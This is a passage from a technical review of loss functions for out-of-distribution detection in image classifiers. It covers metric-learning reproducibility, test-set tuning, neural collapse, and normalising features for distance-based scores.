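Across the 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the training recipe greatly affected detection even without a clustering loss. A plain ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 88.90% over all scores and test sets. AugMix raised this to 89.72%, while Mixup lowered it to 84.13% and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it to 79.65%. A newer torchvision recipe gave the highest accuracy of all, 80.92%, but the lowest AUROC of these networks, 74.33%. The study attributes the declines to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits.

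The SupCon network in the same study averaged 79.02%, near the bottom of this range. This is weak evidence against the loss, because the networks came from different sources and their training recipes differ in many ways. Most of the 21 scores also use logits or particular activation patterns, whereas SupCon's best results have come from distance scores.

### How tuning changed the results in metric learning

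Metric learning, the field that produced triplet loss, trains networks to place similar images close together. It had a similar dispute over whether new losses were better than old ones. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) noted that papers from the previous four years often claimed to more than double the performance of decade-old methods. After comparing the losses under fairer conditions, they concluded that the improvements were "marginal at best".

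The usual test in this field is image search. Researchers train a network on half of a dataset's classes, then check whether images from the other half lie closest to images of their own class. Musgrave and colleagues found that many comparisons had changed the network as well as the loss. Before any training on a dataset of bird species, a GoogLeNet pretrained on ImageNet already matched 41.1% of images to a nearest neighbour of the same species, and a ResNet-50 matched 48.7%. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50 for its own method but compared it with methods that used GoogLeNet, so its method started 7.6 points ahead on birds and 9.6 points ahead on cars.

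Smaller differences appeared only in the code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the published code for some of them used more varied crops. The code for a 2019 paper also froze some of the network's normalisation settings during training. According to a comment in the code, this produced a 2-point gain on birds, but the paper doesn't mention the change.

Musgrave and colleagues used one network for every loss, a BN-Inception pretrained on ImageNet, and kept the image crops and optimiser the same. The network's output was a 128-dimensional vector scaled to length one. Each batch had 32 images, with four from each of eight classes for losses that compare images.

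They then tuned each loss by cross-validation, holding out a different part of the training data in each round and choosing the settings that did best on average over the held-out parts. They did not use the test classes to make this choice. They selected the settings to try with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick promising new values.

Their main measure, mean average precision at R (MAP@R), takes account of more than the closest image. For a query image whose class has $R$ other images in the collection, it looks at the $R$ nearest neighbours:

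$$\mathrm{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of correct images among the first $i$ neighbours if neighbour $i$ is correct, and zero otherwise. If $R$ is 3 and the neighbours are right, wrong and right, MAP@R is $(1 + 0 + 2/3)/3$, or 56%. A measure that checks only the nearest image would give 100%. MAP@R is higher when clusters are well formed, so it should favour losses that produce such clusters. Even so, most losses performed about equally well once Musgrave and colleagues tuned them.

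Two other re-tests from the period used less thorough tuning. Musgrave and colleagues say that Fehérvári and colleagues compared losses under more equal conditions, but covered mainly methods from 2017 or earlier and did not address tuning on test data. Roth and colleagues found many of the same flaws as Musgrave and colleagues at about the same time, but searched only a small set of hyperparameter values around those in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues argue that their wider search, with cross-validation, made the differences between losses so small.

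Zeng and colleagues again found large differences in 2026, but they weighted the centre term in centre contrastive loss heavily, and tuning that weight might well have narrowed the gap.

The metric-learning result applies only partly to OOD detection, because image search involves judging whether two unfamiliar images show the same class, while detection involves judging whether an image is unfamiliar. The protocol may also have made the losses look more alike than they are, since the networks started from ImageNet weights and trained at a very low learning rate ($10^{-6}$), and so may have kept much of their original feature structure. Still, the study is good evidence that a loss can seem better than its rivals because of how researchers set up and tuned the comparison.

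### Test-set tuning, copied baselines and single runs

Most metric-learning papers had no separate validation set. Researchers checked a network on the test classes at intervals during training and reported the best result. Some OOD detection methods have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes results too optimistic.

The size of this effect depends on how many settings one tries and how much the results vary. If ten equally good settings give results that vary randomly along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of the ten will be about $1.54\sigma$ better than average. If FPR95 varied as much as CIDER's did between runs on CIFAR-100, choosing the best of ten equally good settings on the test images would appear to lower it by 5.7 points. PID's sharp peak at one threshold may be an example of this.

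OpenOOD's separate validation classes avoid this problem. Tuning for accuracy on the known classes also avoids it, but may pick settings that detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

Copying baselines causes a different bias. When a paper takes its cross-entropy results from an earlier one, those results reflect the old training recipe, while the new method gets a longer schedule and fresh tuning. The TinyImageNet baseline that researchers reused for years is the clearest example, and PID's 2026 comparison had the same weakness.

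Retraining the baseline is usually better than quoting a published result, but the comparison is fair only if researchers train the baseline as carefully as their own method. Khosla and colleagues quote an accuracy of 78.2% from earlier work for a cross-entropy ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, but their own version reached 77.6%. They reported both figures, so readers can compare SupCon with the stronger baseline. Reporting only their own run would have made SupCon's lead look 0.6 points larger.

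Musgrave and colleagues also criticise papers for reporting small improvements without confidence intervals. The difference between single runs of two methods varies more than either method's result, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ if both are equally variable. For two methods as variable as CIDER, the difference would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points of FPR95, about the size of DHE's reported lead over CIDER on CIFAR-100. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 27 runs of each method. AUROC varies less between runs, so fewer would be enough.

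Tuning can also favor cross-entropy. Researchers have designed and tested most post-hoc scores on standard ResNet-50s. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the feature-reshaping scores ASH, ReAct and SCALE did best or nearly best on the plain baseline network, even though the study retuned them for each network, for example by letting ASH remove 65% to 95% of the activations. ASH's lead over CIDER on ImageNet may therefore come partly from years of work on scores that suit ordinary cross-entropy networks.

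### When a shared recipe is unfair

Training every loss with the same short recipe removes one bias but can introduce another, because some losses need more training than others. *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (Karthik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared networks after different amounts of ImageNet pretraining. When pretraining was short enough, supervised pretraining consistently gave better accuracy than contrastive pretraining on eight other image datasets. With longer pretraining, contrastive pretraining could overtake it on some tasks. The contrastive networks learned without labels, so SupCon, which uses labels, might need less training. The study did not measure OOD detection.

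*One Model, Many Behaviors* includes three ImageNet networks that show how training length affects detection for MoCo v3, another contrastive method that learns without labels. All three had a classifier fitted after the contrastive training.

| MoCo v3 training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 68.99 | 84.11 |
| 300 epochs | 72.84 | 85.34 |
| 1,000 epochs | 74.62 | 85.58 |

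*Results in per cent. AUROC is the average over 21 scores and eight sets of unfamiliar images.*

Training ten times longer raised accuracy by 5.6 points but AUROC by only 1.5, and most of the AUROC gain came in the first 300 epochs. If SupCon behaves similarly, testing it after 100 epochs would underestimate its AUROC, but probably not by enough to explain a large gap in detection.

Small batches could be a greater handicap, since SupCon learns from images of the same class in the same batch. On CIFAR-100, with two views per image, a random batch of 1,024 images gives each view an average of about 21 matches (other views of the same class), including the other view of the same image. With the benchmark's usual batch of 128, the average drops to about 3.5. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a batch of 256 gives only about 1.5, so most matches are views of the same image and the class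 labels contribute little. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because it compares each image with the class weights instead of with other images.

A fair comparison could train models with each loss for several lengths, say 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 passes per image, and tune each loss separately at each length, including its batch size. If cross-entropy leads at 100 passes and SupCon at 1,000, the better loss depends on how long a user can train. If SupCon's lead disappears once cross-entropy also gets 1,000 passes, the original gain came from longer training.

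With 20 trials for each loss at each budget, such a study would take as much computation as 720 of the benchmark's standard 100-epoch runs, not counting repeats with different random seeds. Tuning only at the shortest budget would take far less, but the best settings for 100 epochs may not be the best for 1,000.

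## Whether the losses lead to the same feature geometry

Longer training changes the features as well as the scores. In theory, cross-entropy and SupCon share an ideal arrangement of the training images, in which each class shrinks to a point and the points are equally far apart. If ordinary training gets close to this arrangement, a loss that tightens clusters can add little. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and it's unclear how much the arrangement of the training images matters for detection.

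### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class converge to the class mean, and the means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. The classifier's weight vectors line up with these means, so the network comes to assign each image to the nearest class mean.

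The angle between the classes follows from a short calculation. Suppose the means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ have length one and add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine $c$. Then

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k \Big\rVert_2^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If $K$ directions are equally spaced, the cosine between any two is at least $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors can't be negative. At this minimum, three classes lie 120 degrees apart. The cosine is about −0.11 for ten classes and about −0.01 for a hundred, which is almost a right angle. DHE sets its prototypes to this spacing before training starts.

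### One optimum for cross-entropy and SupCon

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that both losses reach their minimum only in this arrangement. The proof treats the features as points that training can place anywhere, as if the network were flexible enough to produce any arrangement. It also requires equally large classes and at most one more class than the features have dimensions, which a ResNet-18 with 512 features easily satisfies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For cross-entropy, the feature vectors may not exceed a fixed length $\rho$. If the classifier's weight vectors may not exceed length $r$ either, the lowest possible loss is

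$$L_{\min} = \log\left(1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K \rho r}{K-1}\right)\right)$$

For SupCon, all feature vectors have the same length. The proof for SupCon is harder because the loss compares images within a batch, and the best arrangement for one batch depends on how many images of each class it contains. Graf and colleagues therefore considered all possible batches together. They left out the projection head that SupCon normally uses.

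They then trained ResNet-18s with both losses for 100,000 updates at a batch size of 256, about 500 epochs on CIFAR. SupCon came closer to the ideal, with tighter classes and more evenly spaced class means. On CIFAR-10, five times as many updates lowered SupCon's loss from 824.731 to 824.523, closing about 85% of the remaining gap to its theoretical minimum of 824.487. Cross-entropy's loss fell from 0.000248 to 0.000227, closing only about 12% of the gap to its minimum of 0.000076, if that minimum stayed the same during the longer run. The two losses may share an optimum, but cross-entropy approached it very slowly.

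The network's design can also prevent it from reaching the ideal. A standard ResNet ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. The ideal angle is 90.6 degrees for a hundred classes, so the limit hardly matters there, but it is 96.4 degrees for ten. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average of 87.5 degrees between class centres for CIDER and 67.2 degrees for a cross-entropy network trained for 100 epochs. If they measured these angles before the projection head, where the 90-degree limit applies, only CIDER was close to the limit.

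### Differences in accuracy shrink with training

In *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022), Zhou, You and colleagues extended the result to a family of losses that includes label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. Earlier work had covered mean squared error. Their proof also treats the features as free points and assumes equally large classes, but it penalises long features and weights instead of capping their length. For cross-entropy and label smoothing, they show that from every arrangement except the ideal one, some direction still lowers the loss, so training shouldn't get stuck.

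They tested the prediction by varying the network's width and the length of training. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst of the four losses differed by 1.04 percentage points in test accuracy when a narrow network was trained for 100 epochs, and by 0.36 points when a network eight times as wide was trained for 800 epochs. A measure of the spread within classes was about a thousand times smaller for the wider network with longer training.

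| Setting on miniImageNet | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network, 100 epochs | 71.95 | 69.15 | 70.20 | 70.40 | 2.80 |
| Wide network, 800 epochs | 79.30 | 79.62 | 79.32 | 80.20 | 0.90 |

*Test accuracy in per cent, from Zhou and colleagues, averaged over three runs.*

Cross-entropy also went from the best of the four losses in the small setting to the worst in the large one, where it was only 0.02 points behind focal loss. The gap shrank by about two thirds while the average error fell by less than a third, so it narrowed more than we would expect just from every network making fewer mistakes.

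Zhou and colleagues conclude that one loss beats another mainly when training stops short of the optimum. If so, explicit tightening should help less as cross-entropy training gets longer. The centre term in prototype loss, for example, has no effect once an image's features coincide with its prototype. SupCon's early lead could then come from reaching the shared feature arrangement sooner.

The claim that the losses lead to the same feature geometry is still a conjecture for the losses that matter most in OOD detection. Zhou and colleagues did not test SupCon or CIDER, and they measured only accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the spread within classes was still shrinking for some losses after 800 epochs, and small differences in accuracy remained. Most of the cross-entropy baselines in the detection papers trained for 100 or 200 epochs on ordinary ResNets, so they were probably far from collapse.

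### The case that cross-entropy never gets there

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that cross-entropy misses the optimum in practice because it doesn't constrain the length of the features. Doubling every feature vector and halving every classifier weight leaves the logits unchanged but reduces the penalty on large weights. Training can also lower the loss by making the logits larger without improving the angles between classes.

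The formula for the lowest possible loss gives 0.034 for ten ideally spaced classes with $\rho r = 5$. With $\rho r = 10$, the loss is 0.019 even if the classes are only 67.2 degrees apart, as in Ming and colleagues' cross-entropy network, provided each weight vector still points towards its class mean. Longer vectors can therefore lower the loss even when the angles are worse.

Graf and colleagues' proof rules this out by limiting the length, and Zhou and colleagues' proof by penalising it. Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, indirectly limits the features. The disagreement is largely about whether that indirect limit is strong enough.

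The solution Koromilas and colleagues propose is to scale both the features and the classifier weights to length one. An existing loss, NormFace, already does this. It has the same form as CIDER's compactness loss, except that training adjusts the class vectors directly. Their own two losses reverse the comparison. Instead of comparing an image with all the class vectors, they compare a class vector with all the images in the batch. With $u_i$ as the unit-length features of image $i$ and $w_k$ as the unit-length vector of class $k$, the second of them, NONL, is

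$$L_{\mathrm{NONL}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i} \cdot u_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j:\, y_j \neq y_i} \exp(w_{y_i} \cdot u_j / \tau)}$$

The denominator of the other loss, NTCE, sums over every image in the batch, including those of the same class. For a cat picture, this pushes the other cat pictures away from the cat vector, which conflicts with the rest of the loss, and NONL removes that conflict.

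They trained ResNet-18s for 1,000 epochs on each CIFAR dataset and measured the geometry of the training images' features. The table includes ETF+DR, an earlier method that fixes the classifier weights in the ideal arrangement and trains only the rest of the network.

| Training | Spread within classes (ideal 0) | Directions spanned by class means (ideal 9 / 99) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 / 1.05 | 8.6 / 57.1 | 94.6 / 72.1 |
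| ETF+DR | 0.59 / 0.61 | 8.9 / 94.8 | 94.4 / 72.1 |
| NormFace | 0.14 / 0.06 | 9.0 / 96.2 | 94.8 / 72.4 |
| NTCE | 0.10 / 0.05 | 9.0 / 99.0 | 94.7 / 72.9 |
| NONL | 0.16 / 0.06 | 9.0 / 99.0 | 94.9 / 73.6 |
| SupCon | 0.10 / 0.34 | 9.0 / 66.7 | 95.0 / 73.9 |

*CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, from Koromilas and colleagues. The third column gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the class means differ. Accuracy is in per cent.*

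On CIFAR-10, the main difference is that cross-entropy produces looser classes. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy is far from the ideal on both measures, and SupCon also falls well short in how it spaces the classes. The normalised losses come much closer. On four of five measures, they matched cross-entropy's final geometry in less than 7.5% of the training cross-entropy needed.

However, better geometry did not reliably improve accuracy. SupCon was slightly more accurate than NONL on CIFAR-100 despite its worse spacing, and ETF+DR only matched cross-entropy's accuracy despite much better spacing.

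The cross-entropy network may also be a weak example of what long training can do. It reached 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Genç and colleagues reached 77.1% with the same type of network in 100 epochs. Koromilas and colleagues used a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, whereas Zhou and colleagues apparently used five times as much on CIFAR-10 and tuned it for each loss on CIFAR-100. Weight decay limits the length of the vectors, so a stronger setting might have brought cross-entropy closer to collapse. Zhou and colleagues' networks were also larger, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

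Koromilas and colleagues' "out-of-distribution robustness" test measures how often the network correctly classifies ImageNet-C's altered pictures of known classes. They report no tests of detecting unfamiliar classes. NTCE lowered the corruption error from 80.1 to 77.6, but it also made fewer mistakes on clean images (23.3% against 25.0%).

One of their findings could still help detection research. On three of four datasets, using SupCon's class means as the classifier gave the same accuracy as training a separate linear classifier, and on the fourth it gave two points more. Computing the means takes only one pass over the training data, so this method would be a quick way to estimate CIDER's accuracy, which is missing from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

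### Normalising cross-entropy features after training

If free feature length is the problem, one could remove it after training instead. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, did this for the Mahalanobis score. They scale every feature vector to length one before computing the class means $\hat\mu_c$ and the shared covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around those means:

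$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (\hat\phi(x) - \hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\hat\phi(x) - \hat\mu_c), \qquad \hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

The ordinary Mahalanobis score assumes that the feature vectors of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that every class's cloud has the same shape. In a space with a thousand dimensions, the vectors in such a cloud would all have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein found that the lengths in several networks vary far more than that, both within and between classes.

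Normalisation required no retraining and lowered average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, helping all but three. The gains were largest where feature lengths varied most. For a large SwinV2 transformer, FPR95 fell from 41.8% to 24.7%. That 17-point drop is about as large as SupCon's lead over cross-entropy in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, though the networks and test images differ.

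Comparing the study's two ResNet-50s, a standard one and one trained with SupCon, gives a rough answer to whether normalisation recovers the benefit of hyperspherical training.

| Score | Standard ResNet-50 | SupCon ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| MLS | 75.8 | 48.4 |
| kNN | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| ASH | 80.3 | 40.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 95.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0 | 44.5 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent over five sets of unfamiliar images, from Müller and Hein.*

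SupCon leads the standard network by 20.8 points with kNN but only 7.5 with Mahalanobis++. The standard network most likely improves over its kNN result because the Mahalanobis score uses a covariance matrix. Normalisation can't explain the improvement, since the kNN score already normalises the features and the standard network does slightly better with the ordinary Mahalanobis score than with the normalised one. The SupCon network does need normalisation, probably because its training used only the direction of the feature vectors and left their length arbitrary.

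Sun and colleagues normalised the features of both networks, and SupCon still led by 16 points on ImageNet. Normalisation at test time can't explain that lead, although SupCon's longer training might.

SupCon's advantage in the table may also be inflated by a weak baseline. The standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 80.9%, the same as the torchvision network with the lowest average AUROC in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. If both networks were trained with the same heavily regularised recipe, the baseline is an unusually poor detector.

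### When length helps and when it hurts

Müller and Hein show that the ordinary Mahalanobis score can use the length of feature vectors in the wrong direction. In a SwinV2 network, short vectors got familiar-looking scores whether or not the images were familiar. Artificially shortening the vectors of unfamiliar images made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it. Removing the length may therefore help this score, despite Vaze and colleagues' evidence that short vectors are a useful sign of unfamiliar images.

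Longer feature vectors for familiar inputs can help a logit score and harm a distance score. Suppose the cat mean is $(1, 0)$, a cat picture has features $(3, 2)$, and a fox picture has features $(0, 1)$. Ignoring the covariance, the squared distance to the cat mean is 8 for the cat and 2 for the fox, so a distance score would reject the cat first. Scaling the features to length one changes the squared distances to 0.34 and 2, so the score would reject the fox first. A logit with weights $(1, 0)$ is 3 for the cat and 0 for the fox, so it ranks them correctly without scaling.

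Short vectors lower the logits, which makes an image look less familiar, but they can also put it closer to the class means, which makes it look more familiar. So length is worth keeping for MLS but often worth removing for a distance score. Müller and Hein add that unfamiliar images don't have shorter vectors in every network, so length doesn't always help MLS.

### From training clusters to unfamiliar images

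Even perfect collapse fixes only the features of the training images, so it doesn't determine where an unfamiliar input such as a fox lands. With ten ideally spaced classes on the unit sphere, a fox that lands on the dog point is at distance zero from the dogs, and no distance score can detect it. A fox halfway between cat and dog is 0.82 away from both, and one at right angles to all ten classes is 1.41 away from each. The ten class points span only nine of a ResNet-18's 512 feature dimensions, which leaves 503 for that last case. The training loss is the same in all three cases, so in principle the same training geometry can allow excellent detection or none at all.

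Detection also depends on the features of new images from familiar classes. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which the features of training images collapsed but those of test images did not. A familiar test image can therefore land between the class points too, and AUROC depends on how often a familiar test image lies closer to its nearest class point than an unfamiliar image does.

Collapse could still simplify the choice of score. If every training image of a class has the same unit vector $\mu$, the nearest-neighbour distance is just the distance to the closest class point, and

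$$\lVert z - \mu \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\, z \cdot \mu$$

Ranking images by this distance is the same as ranking them by their largest cosine with a class mean. The kNN score and a cosine classifier would then rank images identically, for any $k$ up to the number of training images in a class. The Mahalanobis score would be undefined, because $\hat\Sigma$ would be zero and have no inverse.

Some evidence links earlier collapse to better detection. Müller and Hein describe a 2023 study in which Haas and colleagues normalised features in both training and testing and got better results on an existing benchmark. Haas and colleagues suggested that early collapse might be the reason, but normalisation also changes other things, including the effect of feature length.

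### What tighter classes may discard

Transfer learning is a related test because it measures how well features learned on one set of classes distinguish others. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith et al., 2020) studies this and discusses earlier work in which label smoothing and dropout, both of which can improve accuracy, produced features that transferred worse. Koromilas and colleagues cite the paper for the risk that, after training on broad classes, collapsed features may no longer distinguish the finer types within each class. The same loss of detail could make a fox harder to tell from a dog.

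Some evidence points the other way. Kornblith and colleagues also cite work in which losses that separated the classes more gave better results in image retrieval. In Koromilas and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier on frozen NONL features averaged 70.7% over eight new datasets, compared with 67.0% for cross-entropy. On car models, which require fine distinctions, the scores were 38.1% and 25.9%.

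ETF+DR did much worse, averaging 54.6% overall and 9.8% on cars, even though its classes were tighter and more evenly spaced than cross-entropy's in the CIFAR measurements. So two methods can both move the training images closer to collapse but have opposite effects on new classes. Koromilas and colleagues accept that collapse may still harm distinctions within broad classes, since their transfer tests did not cover these.
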